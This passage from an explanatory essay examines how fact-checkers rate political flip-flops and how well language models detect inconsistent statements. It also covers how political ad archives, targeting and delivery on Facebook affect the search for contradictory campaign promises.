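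The accusation came up again at a debate after the fact-check. A moderator asked Rubio in what sense Cruz had lied by saying that Rubio told Spanish and English speakers different things, according to Grabien's *Rubio Struggles Explaining Flip-Flop on DACA*.

Fiske's article on the undercover recording of Glenn Youngkin also checked his opponent's description of what he had said. When fact-checkers check only the accuser, the politician whose consistency is in doubt gets no rating. Mediaite's *Florida DSA Candidate Shifts Positions*, an opinion piece, criticized PolitiFact for correcting a Republican in Florida instead of examining her left-wing opponent's shifting positions. The piece was plainly partisan, but the Flip-O-Meter exists for questions about whether a politician's positions have shifted.

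### Three cases to sort

Here are three invented cases about the crop subsidy, which the reader may like to sort before going on.

1. In March the candidate promises farmers to keep the subsidy. Grain prices double over the summer, and in August she tells donors she will end it.
2. She tells farmers she will keep the subsidy. The same week, she tells donors she will keep it for small farms.
3. She votes against a farm bill, then tells farmers that it gave them too little and donors that it cost too much.

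In the first case the conditions changed, but the politician would probably still get a Full Flop on the Flip-O-Meter. Adair reported that Newt Gingrich got one in 2011 for calling for a no-fly zone over Libya and then opposing it after Obama imposed one, though Gingrich could have argued that events had moved on. If the politician in the first case kept repeating her March promise to the farmers, she would be contradicting herself, but the rating would not show that.

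The narrower promise in the second case looks like Newsom's, but no time passed between the two promises, so a scale for changes over time fits it badly. If large farmers were in the hall when she made the first promise, she contradicted it by telling donors she would take away those farmers' subsidy. If everybody in the hall had a small farm, "the subsidy" may have meant only the part they receive.

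The politician in the third case would earn a No Flip, because her vote and her opposition to the bill stay the same. Her two reasons can both be true, since an expensive bill can still give farmers very little, so this is an emphasis shift. But if the next bill costs more and gives farmers more, the farmers will expect her to vote for it and the donors will expect her to vote against it. A checker who looked only at her vote would miss these conflicting expectations.

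### Do they agree, and whom do they check?

A rating is more convincing if a second fact-checker would have reached it too. FactCheck.org's *Facts on Rubio's Immigration Record* also examined Cruz's claim about Rubio and called it overly broad, which is consistent with PolitiFact's rating of Half True. But one shared verdict is weak evidence that ratings are reliable, and this one concerned whether an accusation was accurate rather than whether a politician had been consistent.

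There is better data on how well ordinary people agree about inconsistency. In *Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025), at least five crowd workers labeled each of 698 pairs of political statements as unrelated, consistent or one of three types of inconsistent. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.528, compared with 0.86 for the coders who sorted Israeli leaders' messages into dovish, equivocal and hawkish. The tasks differ, and a professional fact-checker can look up the context and discuss it with an editor. Still, it seems harder to judge how two statements relate than which side one statement is on. Some workers saw the same pair twice by mistake, and they sometimes changed their answers, mostly from one type of inconsistency to another.

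Fact-checkers also choose whom to check. A December 2025 copy of PolitiFact's *Latest Half Flip Fact-checks* lists 29 separate ratings going back to March 2015. Politicians from Wisconsin, which has about 2% of the US population, received 13 of them. Wisconsin had close elections and a governor running for president, but reporters at the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel also produced PolitiFact ratings. A senator from a state without such a partner could probably contradict herself with less risk of being fact-checked.

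The more common complaint is that fact-checkers are partisan in choosing what to check. The conservative site NewsBusters counted PolitiFact's ratings of officials over the first ten months of 2025. Its *PARTISAN TILT* reports that 110 of 130 checks of Republicans (85%) ended in Mostly False or worse, against 13 of 45 checks of Democrats (29%). Trump received 50 of these ratings in 54 checks, but without him the Republican figure would still be 60 of 76 (79%). For the first quarter of 2026, NewsBusters' *Zero Lies!* (2026) counted such ratings in 22 of 32 checks of Republicans and none of 11 checks of Democrats.

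These numbers aren't enough to explain the imbalance in the published ratings. PolitiFact might pick weaker claims by Republicans or judge them more harshly, or Republican officials might have made more false claims in that period. Distinguishing these explanations would require people to rate a random sample of statements from both parties without knowing who made them. The Half Flips are less lopsided, with 17 for Republicans, 11 for Democrats and one for a businessman.

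PolitiFact defends itself mostly by citing its procedures and intentions. At least three editors decide each Truth-O-Meter rating, and Holan, writing for the site, answered partisan critics by promising "fact-focused, independent reporting". The editors can correct one reporter's harsh verdict, but they vote only after somebody has chosen the claim to check. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the Post's column was fair either. Its critics included Trump and what Columbia Journalism Review called "left-wing Twitter".

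PolitiFact's launch article says its reporters begin a Flip-O-Meter check when somebody accuses a candidate of flipping. The accusers are usually rivals, who often get their material from trackers. So a contradiction that no rival has noticed, or that both parties prefer to ignore, is unlikely to reach a fact-checker.

### Asking a model whether two statements conflict

Software could in principle search for contradictions without waiting for an accusation. The standard technique, natural language inference, gives a model two texts and has it classify whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, which researchers call neutral. A typical classifier gives each of these three labels a probability and picks the highest. For "I will keep the crop subsidy" and "I will end the crop subsidy", it might give 1% to entailment, 3% to neutral and 96% to contradiction (invented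 figures).

Political statements often clash less directly. Sagimbayeva and colleagues therefore split inconsistency into three types:

- In a surface contradiction, the words alone show that both statements can't be true.
- In a factual inconsistency, the reader needs to know something about the world, for instance that generous social benefits are hard to combine with lower taxes.
- In an indirect inconsistency, the statements pull towards opposite values, as when a politician praises the family and wants parents to pay for daycare.

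Only the first type clearly meets the test used here for a contradiction. Many indirect inconsistencies would count as shifts in emphasis or ordinary compromises between values.

Sagimbayeva and colleagues gave large language models the same instructions as the crowd workers, ran each pair five times and took the most common answer. The table shows how well the two best models and a single person predicted the label that most workers chose. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The ceiling is an estimate of how well a new group of workers could have done.

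| | Any inconsistency | Surface contradiction | Factual inconsistency | Indirect inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| One person | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The models were about as good as one person at noticing that a pair of statements was inconsistent. They were also about as poor as one person at identifying the type of inconsistency. Each model overused some labels. Llama 3.3 labelled too many pairs as indirect inconsistencies, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled too many as factual. Both leading models date from 2024, and a model from 2026 would probably score higher. But people disagree with each other about these labels, so it couldn't score far above the level of human agreement.

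The test was also easier than real fact-checking in some ways. The statements were single sentences, mostly from German and Swiss websites that match voters with parties. The researchers first looked for real cases of parties contradicting themselves, but these were rare and took a long time to collect. They therefore made many of the contradictory pairs by combining a proposal with the comment of a party that opposed it.

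Everyone was to assume that the same speaker had made both statements on the same day, but in practice somebody has to establish that. In one of the real cases, the manifesto of the AfD, a far-right German party, called for fewer farm subsidies. After big farmers' protests, the party's Instagram page demanded that a diesel refund for farmers be doubled. A model could flag the pair, but the wording alone wouldn't show whether the party had changed its policy or was telling farmers what it wouldn't tell other voters.

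A model that checks every pair of a politician's statements for contradictions can produce thousands of false alarms. A politician with 1,000 recorded statements has 499,500 possible pairs. If 10 of them are real contradictions, and the model finds all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a reporter would have to read about 5,000 pairs to find those 10. Sagimbayeva and colleagues suggest sorting statements by topic first. With 50 topics of 20 statements each, there are only 9,500 pairs within topics, and the same error rate gives about 95 false alarms, which a reporter could check in a day or two. But the model would then miss a contradiction between a statement filed under farming and one filed under taxes.

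### Fewer people to check the results

Someone still has to read what a program flags, and the number of organisations that do such work is falling. Duke University's Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) reported 443, but the Lab later found projects it had missed and now puts the fall over the year at about 4%. In 2025, 10 projects started and more than 30 stopped.

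Money is a large part of the problem. In early 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, ended the US programme in which fact-checkers rated misinformation on its platforms. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed that year after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. In a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, a professional body, three-quarters of respondents described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff. The network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) reports that the share of fact-checkers facing lawsuits rose from 16.4% to 20.4%, and that they covered every topic category less than the year before.

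Checks of consistency have also become rarer. Kessler took a buyout from the Post in July 2025, and the paper dropped the column and its upside-down Pinocchio rating. PolitiFact lists six Half Flips for statements made in 2022, one for 2023, none for 2024, even though it was a presidential election year, and one for 2025.

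## Public archives of political ads, from 2018

A fact-checker may never learn of an ad on social media, because the campaign and the platform choose who sees it. Since 2018 the largest platforms have run ad archives, which in principle let anyone look up a political ad after it has run.

### After the 2016 election

The 2016 US presidential election prompted the archives. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Donald Trump's campaign ran up to 175,000 variants of the same Facebook ad in a day. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, bought thousands of ads to divide Americans and lower Black turnout, aiming some of them at users interested in topics such as "African-American history". Outsiders couldn't look up any of these ads. The Honest Ads Act, a bill in Congress, would have forced platforms to publish ads along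 with their targeting, but it never passed, and the platforms designed their own archives.

Facebook opened its archive in May 2018, Twitter in June and Google in August. Facebook included ads about social issues as well as candidates, while Google at first covered only ads about federal candidates and office-holders. Twitter showed every account's ads from the past seven days and kept more detail, including spending, for federal campaigns. An ad about the crop subsidy that an interest group ran that summer would have stayed in Facebook's archive for years, disappeared from Twitter's after a week and never appeared in Google's.

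In late 2019 Twitter banned political ads, and Google limited political advertisers to targeting by age, sex and location. Facebook kept political ads and most of its targeting options, so most of the research concerns Facebook and its sister platform Instagram.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose the candidate with the two subsidy promises makes the first one in a Facebook ad. The table shows roughly what the archive would publish, with invented values for the fields that *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) lists for US ads.

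| Field | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Friends of the Candidate | Who gave the sponsor the money |
| Text | "I will keep the crop subsidy" | Nothing |
| Dates | 1 to 7 October | Nothing |
| Spending | $100–$199 | The exact sum |
| Views | 10,000–15,000 | How many people, since one person can see an ad twice |
| Age of viewers | 21% aged 55–64, and so on for six age groups | Occupation, income, politics |
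| Sex of viewers | 52% women | The same |
| Region of viewers | Iowa | Town or neighbourhood |

The spending ranges matter little for a single ad, but the uncertainty adds up over a whole campaign. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, added up the ranges for 4.2 million political ads and got a total between $944 million and $1.43 billion.

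Suppose the candidate runs a second ad in the same week, "I will end the crop subsidy", on the same budget. She shows the first to people interested in farming and the second to people interested in investing. The two archive entries could be identical except for the text. Anyone who found both would have her contradiction in writing, which most trackers never get. But they couldn't tell whether she had hidden the second ad from the first audience. Her staff could claim they were testing two drafts on the same mixed public, and nothing in the archive would disprove it.

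Facebook has published some targeting information since May 2022, but only as totals for each advertiser, not for each ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues give the example of an advertiser with two ads, whose entry lists an interest in NPR once and an interest in the reality show *Duck Dynasty* once. The entry would be the same whether the advertiser sent one ad to each group or a single ad to both.

Researchers approved by Meta can see how individual ads published since August 2020 were targeted. But if a campaign gives Facebook a file of names, email addresses or phone numbers and shows an ad only to the people on it, researchers can see that the campaign used a list, but not who was on it. For a candidate who already keeps separate mailing lists for farmers and donors, uploading those lists is therefore both the most convenient and the least visible way to show the two groups different ads.

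The published interests also need interpreting. In January 2022 Facebook removed targeting options that referred to sensitive subjects, including political affiliation. Sapiezynski and colleagues then looked for innocent-sounding interests that could replace them. They uploaded lists of registered voters and used Facebook's planning tool to find how many people on each list shared an interest. For example, 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats were interested in the musician Ted Nugent. They scored the skew by dividing the difference between the two percentages by their sum, which gives about 0.4 on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). They found that advertisers on both sides spent millions of dollars targeting interests with a strong partisan or racial skew before the 2022 midterm elections.

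### Who the campaign chose and who the platform chose

The advertiser chooses who may see an ad (targeting), and the platform then chooses who in that group does see it (delivery). The age, sex and region in an archive entry describe delivery, but readers can easily mistake them for the campaign's targeting.

Platforms have to choose who sees an ad because few advertisers can afford to reach everyone they target. Each time Facebook can show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also favours ads it estimates are relevant to the user. If the candidate aimed both of her subsidy ads at everyone in Iowa, farmers might still see mostly the first and investors mostly the second. She would be responsible for contradicting herself in public, but Facebook would have separated the audiences.

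In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested how far Facebook does this by buying about $13,700 of political ads. Facebook tells advertisers where their viewers live but not which party they support. The researchers therefore uploaded public voter records for only Democrats from one half of North Carolina and only Republicans from the other, so that a viewer's region revealed their party. They repeated the test with the parties swapped between the halves, in case people in one half used Facebook more.

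The researchers aimed an ad from Bernie Sanders's campaign, one from Trump's and a neutral one encouraging people to vote at these voters, at the same time and on the same budget. Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad, 47% of those who saw the neutral ad and 39% of those who saw the Trump ad.

Users might have caused this skew by clicking on ads they liked, so Ali and colleagues also ran three ads that looked identical to users, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Everyone who clicked went to the same voting information, but Facebook's software was shown Trump's website for one ad, Sanders's for another and a neutral page for the third. Delivery was still skewed, and reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much when the software had been shown Sanders's website. So Facebook was at least partly judging the ads before it saw how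 anyone reacted.

In a week-long test on an audience that Facebook classed as conservative, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad reached 17,964, or 18% fewer. Reaching a thousand liberals cost $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad. If something similar holds for farmers and donors, a candidate has to pay extra to show both groups the same promise.

Ali and colleagues found no significant skew when they targeted people who had donated to the campaigns, perhaps because Facebook had too little data about them. The skew was also smaller for larger audiences. The researchers ran their own ads on tiny budgets, so the gaps may be a different size in a presidential campaign.

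*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compares the targeted and actual audiences of 81,549 ads that parties ran in Germany's 2021 federal election, using targeting data that Meta reserves for approved researchers. The ads cost €9.8 million and drew more than 1.1 billion views. For 72.3% of them, the party used criteria beyond age, sex and location to narrow its audience. The far-right AfD reached 12.9% more men than it had targeted. The Greens reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men than they had targeted.

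Prices differed even more. An average AfD ad got 203 views per euro, and an average Green ad got 36. Some of this gap comes from the parties' choice of audiences, since some cost more to reach than others. Bär and colleagues trained a model to predict views per euro from everything Meta disclosed about each ad, and it explained only 40% of the variation. The rest may depend on Facebook's delivery system or on other things that Meta doesn't publish.

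Populist ads again reached men disproportionately in the 2024 European Parliament elections. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) analysed over 110,000 ads from 25 countries, concentrating on ads that weren't targeted by sex. They subtracted the female share of viewers from the male share, and found the difference was 6.2 points higher for populist parties than for others, after allowing for content, timing, country and the ages targeted. They describe this as a male share 6 points higher, but it means about 3 points more men and 3 points fewer women, for example 57% men instead of 54%. The effect is modest, and parties could have produced some of it by targeting hobbies that are popular mostly with men.

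### How much the archives miss

An archive is useful for finding contradictions only if it contains both of the conflicting ads. Facebook relies on advertisers to declare their political ads, then tries to detect the ones they didn't declare. Its archive shows ads not identified as political only while they are running, so an undeclared political ad that Facebook fails to detect disappears from public view when the campaign stops paying for it.

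Le Pochat and colleagues avoided this problem by copying the ads every day while they were still visible. Between July 2020 and February 2021 they collected 4.2 million political and 29.6 million non-political ads from 215,030 pages. They looked for missed political ads on pages that clearly belonged to candidates, parties and similar groups. Facebook's rules required those pages to declare every ad, so the researchers didn't have to decide for themselves which ads were political.

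These pages ran 116,963 undeclared ads that Facebook didn't detect within two weeks, or 4.5% of their ads worldwide. On pages that described themselves as political, Facebook missed 0.85% of ads in the United States but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia.

The US archive was nearly complete because American campaigns declared almost all their ads; Facebook's detection added little. Core political advertisers in the United States failed to declare 11,356 ads, and Facebook caught 416 of them, or 3.7%. Worldwide, it caught 4.9%. An American campaign that wanted to hide an ad would therefore probably have succeeded.

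Facebook also labelled many ads political that weren't. In a sample of 300 ads it had detected in the United States, Le Pochat and colleagues judged 55% to be non-political and couldn't agree on another 23%. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas that invited people to look at new cars. Wrongly labelled ads hinder a search for contradictions less than the missing ads do.

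The missed-ad figures are probably too low, because the researchers followed only pages with at least one known political ad and so missed any advertiser whose political ads had all gone unnoticed. In *Beyond the Guidelines*, Bouchaud and Liénard (2024) had data on every ad aimed at EU countries, which a new law required Meta to release. They estimated that Meta caught 7.7% of undeclared political ads in 16 countries, and that over 60% of the ads it did label political fell outside its own definition. Detection was about as poor as it had been three years earlier.

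### Volunteers' browsers, and Facebook's response

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU), who worked on the Le Pochat study, also ran a project that didn't depend on Facebook's archive. In 2020 their team released Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed each volunteer, along with Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them. It could therefore find political ads that were missing from the archive, and it linked individual ads to some targeting information. If a farmer and an investor had both installed it, it would have collected the two subsidy ads with evidence of who each was aimed at.

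This depends on volunteers seeing the ads, which is less likely the more narrowly a campaign targets them. Suppose that 1 Facebook user in 10,000 is a volunteer (an invented figure). If 10,000 people see each of two conflicting ads, the chance that at least one volunteer sees a given ad is 63%, and the chance that volunteers see both is about 40%. If only 1,000 people see each ad, the chance that volunteers see both falls below 1%.

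In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that NYU stop collecting the data. The researchers refused, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the ad archive's API.

Facebook said that the extension broke its ban on automated data collection and gathered information about users who hadn't agreed to it. The researchers replied that those "users" were advertisers, whose names were on the ads. Facebook also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. An FTC official wrote two days later that the order didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest, and Facebook conceded that the order hadn't required it to act. Facebook had some reason to be cautious, because the data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal had also left through an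 academic's app, although that app collected people's profiles rather than ads, as Ad Observer did. Facebook had been able to shut out researchers who were examining it, and they had no other source for most of what they studied.

### The European law, and the platforms that left

The European Union tried to replace voluntary disclosure with legal duties. Regulation 2024/900, adopted on 13 March 2024, applied in full from 10 October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*, platforms have to label each political ad and disclose its sponsor, its cost, the election or issue it concerns and how it was targeted. Under these rules, the entries for the two subsidy ads would differ. Advertisers may use personal data for targeting only with people's explicit consent, and may not use data that reveal characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinion.

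Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the law began to apply, citing "operational challenges and legal uncertainties". Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop too, and did so on 6 October, four days before the law began to apply. Candidates could still post for free, but ad archives don't include those posts.

Google also erased its archive of EU political ads, according to *Présentation de l'équipe sur les publicités politiques en ligne* (2025), from a French research team at Cnam. Meta keeps political ads for seven years, so its archive is now losing its oldest entries. *The disappearing ad library*, by Who Targets Me, a British group that monitors political ads, says the first American ads were due to disappear in May 2025, British ones from that November and EU ones from April 2026. If a politician's career lasts longer than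 seven years, the record of her early ads will be lost before it ends, unless somebody has made a copy.

Political ads continued to run on Meta's platforms after the ban. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a report by the civil liberties group Liberties, covers the campaign for Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. One group linked to the pro-government camp had launched 183 political ads since the ban. Meta later classed 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences. Meta removed individual ads but didn't stop the group from resubmitting them with small changes.

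Other Hungarian pages hid who was behind them. Some imitated the style of opposition parties and promoted their candidates, apparently to split the opposition vote. The parties denied any connection. When the named sponsor is false, an investigator can't tie two conflicting ads to one politician, even if an archive has kept both.

The newest audit covers Cyprus's parliamentary election of 24 May 2026. Two researchers searched the platforms' general ad libraries for the names of the parties and all 753 candidates. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that they found at least 2,457 political ads that Meta had sold despite its ban on them, many to candidates' official accounts. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta removed less than 1% of the ads while they were running. TikTok, which has banned political ads since 2019,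 carried 887 from 67 advertisers. On Google, which checks advertisers' identities, the researchers found one offender, with 15 ads.

Meta issued 687 takedown notices within 30 hours of meeting with the researchers, and TikTok removed 631 ads within five days of its own meeting with them. Each researcher had spent about a month on the project. Searching for the names of candidates and parties was enough to find so many ads that the companies could presumably have run the same search themselves.

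Since Meta banned political ads in the EU, any it still carries there are undeclared, the kind it has always been worst at finding. Its general ad library still shows ads of all kinds, but Liberties found such libraries hard to search and sometimes missing data. The ban has also hurt some harmless advertisers. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* reports that Meta at first rejected every ad from Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking site.

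The regulation also calls for a European repository to collect online political ads from all platforms in a common format and keep them for seven years after they last ran. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expected it in April 2026 at the earliest. In mid-April, Liberties was still urging the European Commission to build it quickly, and noted that Hungary had gone through its campaign without a working authority to enforce the law. A finished repository would help with platforms that still sell political ads openly. To cover the Hungarian and Cypriot ads, it would also have to include ads that platforms later removed or reclassified, as Liberties recommends.

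### Rules outside the EU

The US federal government has relied on the platforms' own policies, although some states have gone further. In 2022 a judge in Washington State fined Meta almost $25 million for repeatedly breaking a state law that requires sellers of political ads to disclose who bought them and whom they reached. Britain's Elections Act 2022 makes online campaigners state who is behind their material but doesn't require an archive.

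A 2018 Canadian law requires large platforms to publish a register of political ads around elections, and Google responded by refusing such ads in 2019. Brazil's electoral court ordered platforms to keep a searchable archive in February 2024, and Google stopped selling political ads there that May. Facebook kept selling them in both countries, so requiring an archive doesn't necessarily make a platform stop. The EU's law required much more than an archive, including consent for targeting, and Facebook, like Google, stopped selling political ads there.

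## The search for contradictory political ads, from 2018

Journalists and researchers have gone through many thousands of ads since the archives opened, and have found hardly any examples of politicians making incompatible promises. Many people had expected the archives to expose such promises. A study of the 2019 European election, published by Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, described the danger that politicians could spread contradictory positions online and so conceal their real programme.

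### From a pile of ads to a pair

A researcher first collects one sponsor's ads. This can be hard because a party's head office, local branches and candidates may all advertise from separate pages. If two branches promise different things, they may just disagree with each other. She then groups the ads by issue, works out who saw each one, and compares ads on the same issue that reached different people.

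Comparing every pair of ads quickly becomes impractical as the number of ads grows. With 200 ads there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, which would take about 55 hours at ten seconds a pair. If the ads divide evenly into ten issues and are compared only within each issue, there are 1,900 pairs, which would take about five hours.

Removing copies can reduce the number of pairs to compare even further. The FDP, Germany's pro-business liberal party, ran 899 ads in three weeks of the 2021 federal election campaign, but only 124 were distinct (Schulze 2024, *Microtargeting im Kampf um junge Wähler*). Comparing only the distinct ads cuts the number of pairs from 403,651 to 7,626. But a program that removes near-copies has to be set carefully, or it will treat "I will keep the crop subsidy" and "I will end the crop subsidy" as the same ad.

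The hardest step is working out who saw each ad, because the public archives don't show which interests a campaign targeted. So the two best-known searches relied on volunteers whose browsers recorded the ads they saw.

### Exxon, Comcast and a ballot campaign

In *How Facebook’s Ad System Lets Companies Talk Out of Both Sides of Their Mouths* (2021), The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, looked for advertisers that had aimed different ads at liberals and conservatives. It used data that Ad Observer's volunteers had collected between June 2020 and March 2021.

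Its main example was the oil company ExxonMobil, with 18 ads aimed at liberals and 15 at conservatives. Exxon told liberals about capturing carbon and a new mask design it had helped mass-produce. It told conservatives that oil and gas were "THE engine that powers America's economy", that pipelines kept energy affordable, and that they should help stop "unnecessary regulations" from slowing energy growth.

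The Markup thought that many of these ads implied contradictory attitudes to the urgency of dealing with climate change. That's a fair description, but a company can develop carbon capture and oppose regulation at the same time, so this is an emphasis shift. An even clearer example is the cable company Comcast, which told liberals that it provided internet access for children from poor families, and conservatives that it was the "#1 employer of veterans".

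The data also had gaps. Facebook doesn't disclose every targeting choice, so Exxon may have shown some of the same ads to other political groups. The Markup found through its own panel of Facebook users that Exxon had aimed at least 13 ads at people on lists it had uploaded, using data from a broker. Facebook hadn't classed most of the Exxon ads as political, so it didn't publish what they cost. When The Markup asked about them, Facebook said some should have carried a political label and took those down.

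The closest thing to an election promise came from All Voters Vote, a campaign to amend Florida's constitution to open party primaries to people who weren't registered with the party. Its ads offered a say to "every voter" when aimed at liberals and to "every American taxpayer" when aimed at conservatives. Both ads were for the same amendment, and for the second the campaign picked a word that conservatives would like. Some taxpayers can't vote, such as 16-year-olds with jobs, but it's hard to believe that anyone who saw the second ad thought the amendment would let them.

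The Markup reported that few examples had surfaced of candidates making contradictory promises in narrowly targeted ads. It also found that few political advertisers addressed partisans on both sides, and that most of those who did were ballot campaigns and trade groups. A candidate who advertises only to her own side can't use ads to tell the other side something different. Most companies don't split their message by party either, and Bridget Barrett, who researches political communication, gave The Markup a practical reason: "Good, consistent branding is hard enough to do for one audience."

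### The FDP's climate ads

The strongest candidate for a counterexample comes from Germany. In April 2021 *ZDF Magazin Royale*, a satirical show on public television, asked viewers to install a browser extension from the British monitoring group Who Targets Me that logged the political ads they saw on Facebook. About 4,000 people had it during that year's federal election, according to noyb (2021), a Vienna-based privacy group that worked with the programme.

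Schulze describes two sets of FDP ads about climate change that the show found. One was for people whom Facebook classed as frequent travellers, and said that the answer to climate change was innovation and creative approaches rather than restrictions and bans. The other was for people interested in green topics, and promised that the party would fight climate change with a clear limit on CO2.

Schulze thinks the two messages are compatible, and the FDP has a good defence. A government can cap a country's total emissions, sell permits up to the cap and let companies decide how to stay under it. It doesn't have to ban flights, and companies that find cheaper ways to cut emissions make money. On this reading, both ads describe the same policy, and each audience saw the part it would like.

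Still, these two ads are much closer to a contradiction than anything Exxon did. They address the same question in the same campaign, and a cap is a restriction, even if it isn't a ban. As the cap tightened, flying would probably get more expensive, which is what a frequent traveller would most want to know. The ads contradict each other if the FDP meant that there would be no restrictions of any kind. But it seems more likely that the party meant only that it preferred innovation, because it also campaigned openly on fighting climate change through innovation instead of bans. In that case, the difference is a shift in emphasis that misleads by leaving something out.

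The pair of ads would have been easy to miss without the volunteers. The University of Mainz's *Weekly Analyse der Posts & Ads zur Bundestagswahl 21* (2021) found that 93% of the FDP's ads in one week of the campaign cost no more than €99 each. Ads that cheap reach few people, so few volunteers see them.

The ads also led to a legal dispute, over data protection rather than contradictions. In March 2023 noyb filed complaints with data protection authorities in Berlin and Bavaria against six parties: the CDU, the SPD, the Greens, the Left, the AfD and the small Ecological Democratic Party. It argued that Facebook had worked out users' political views and that the parties had used those views to choose who saw their ads. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives political opinions special protection. The Berlin authority soon also opened an investigation into a seventh party, the FDP.

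noyb later complained that the authorities still hadn't decided any of the cases. It also claimed that some parties had run ads suggesting that a vote for them was a vote for "diametrically opposed policies". This is a good deal stronger than Schulze's reading of the FDP ads, and noyb was a party to the dispute. A ruling in its favour would establish that the parties had used personal data illegally, but it wouldn't settle whether any of them had contradicted itself, which the GDPR doesn't forbid.

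### One sponsor behind opposing pages

The Internet Research Agency used targeted ads to tell two audiences opposite things, and its ads are sometimes cited as proof that targeted advertising lets one sponsor do this. But no politician standing for election could copy the agency's method.

On 10 May 2018, Democrats on the House intelligence committee released 3,517 Facebook ads bought by Russia's Internet Research Agency, along with how each one was targeted. *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (Ribeiro, Henrique and colleagues, 2018) found that the ads led to 462 different destinations, mostly Facebook pages. Two pages named Blacktivist accounted for about 21% of all views, and one named Cops Are Heroes for about 3%.

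To measure how divisive the ads were, Ribeiro and colleagues showed 485 of the most successful ones from before the election to 2,886 Americans in three surveys. They scored each ad by dividing the gap between the average liberal and average conservative answers by the largest possible gap. On a five-point approval scale, a score of 0.5 means the two groups were two points apart. About a fifth of the ads scored above 0.5, and the average score for approval was 0.34, or roughly 1.4 points.

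People also clicked on the ads at an average rate of 10.8%, compared with 0.9% for Facebook ads in general. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to efficient targeting. They may be right, but the 0.9% figure comes from ads for businesses such as shops and gyms, and people may click more readily on a slogan about who they are than on an offer of gym membership.

Each page was consistent with itself, so someone who followed Blacktivist for a year would have had no reason to suspect that the same office was also praising the police to other people. The agency had no position of its own to contradict, but it lied about who was speaking. A researcher who collects one named sponsor's ads and compares them in pairs would miss this, because the two pages look like two sponsors until someone connects the accounts.

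### What larger studies have measured

Finding out how common contradictions are requires studying large numbers of ads, not just famous cases. The most thorough comparison covers the 2018 US elections, in which 1,032 candidates advertised on both television and Facebook. Television is a rough control because everyone watching a channel sees the same ad. If targeting tempts candidates to vary their message, their Facebook ads should vary more than their television ads.

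Political scientists trained software to guess a sponsor's party and ideology from the words and images in an ad. By this measure, a candidate's Facebook ads varied more than her television ads and were further from the political centre, by about a fifth of the distance between a leading progressive and a leading moderate among House Democrats. Men tended to see more right-wing ads from the same candidate than women did, although it is unclear from the data whether the campaign or Facebook's delivery system was responsible.

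But this variation is in how partisan an ad looks, and a candidate can vary that without contradicting herself, for example by praising gun owners in one ad and teachers in another. The same comparison also suggests why contradictions might be rare. Facebook ads were about 10 percentage points less likely than television ads to mention any policy issue, and they attacked opponents less. Candidates seem to have used Facebook mainly to rally existing supporters. Bär and colleagues cite similar findings elsewhere that some parties avoid specific issues and run ads that introduce a candidate or remind people to vote, which contain no policy position for another ad to contradict.

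*How parties court voters online* (European Data Journalism Network, 2019) reported Der Spiegel's analysis of ads in Germany for that year's European election. In an initial look, the journalists found no sign that parties were making different pledges to different groups. This is some evidence about men and women, because the archive recorded viewers' sex and the SPD had shown more than two-thirds of its ads to only one sex. It is much weaker evidence about groups defined by their interests, because Facebook refused to publish the exact targeting. Most of the CDU's ads were videos without text, so the journalists couldn't reliably assess even which issues the party stressed. A later study for Medienanstalt NRW found that in 2021 parties aimed the content of some ads only at women or only at young people.

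Haßler, Wurst and colleagues (2024), in *A Consistent Picture?*, tested consistency more directly. They collected Facebook posts and ads from Germany's parliamentary parties in the four weeks before the 2021 election: 1,029 organic (unpaid) posts, 1,197 posts the parties paid to boost, and 2,643 ads. Trained coders recorded which of eight issue areas each one addressed. In organic posts, the parties mostly kept to issues that voters already associated with them. In boosted posts and ads, most parties stressed social policy, including some that voters didn't particularly associate with it.

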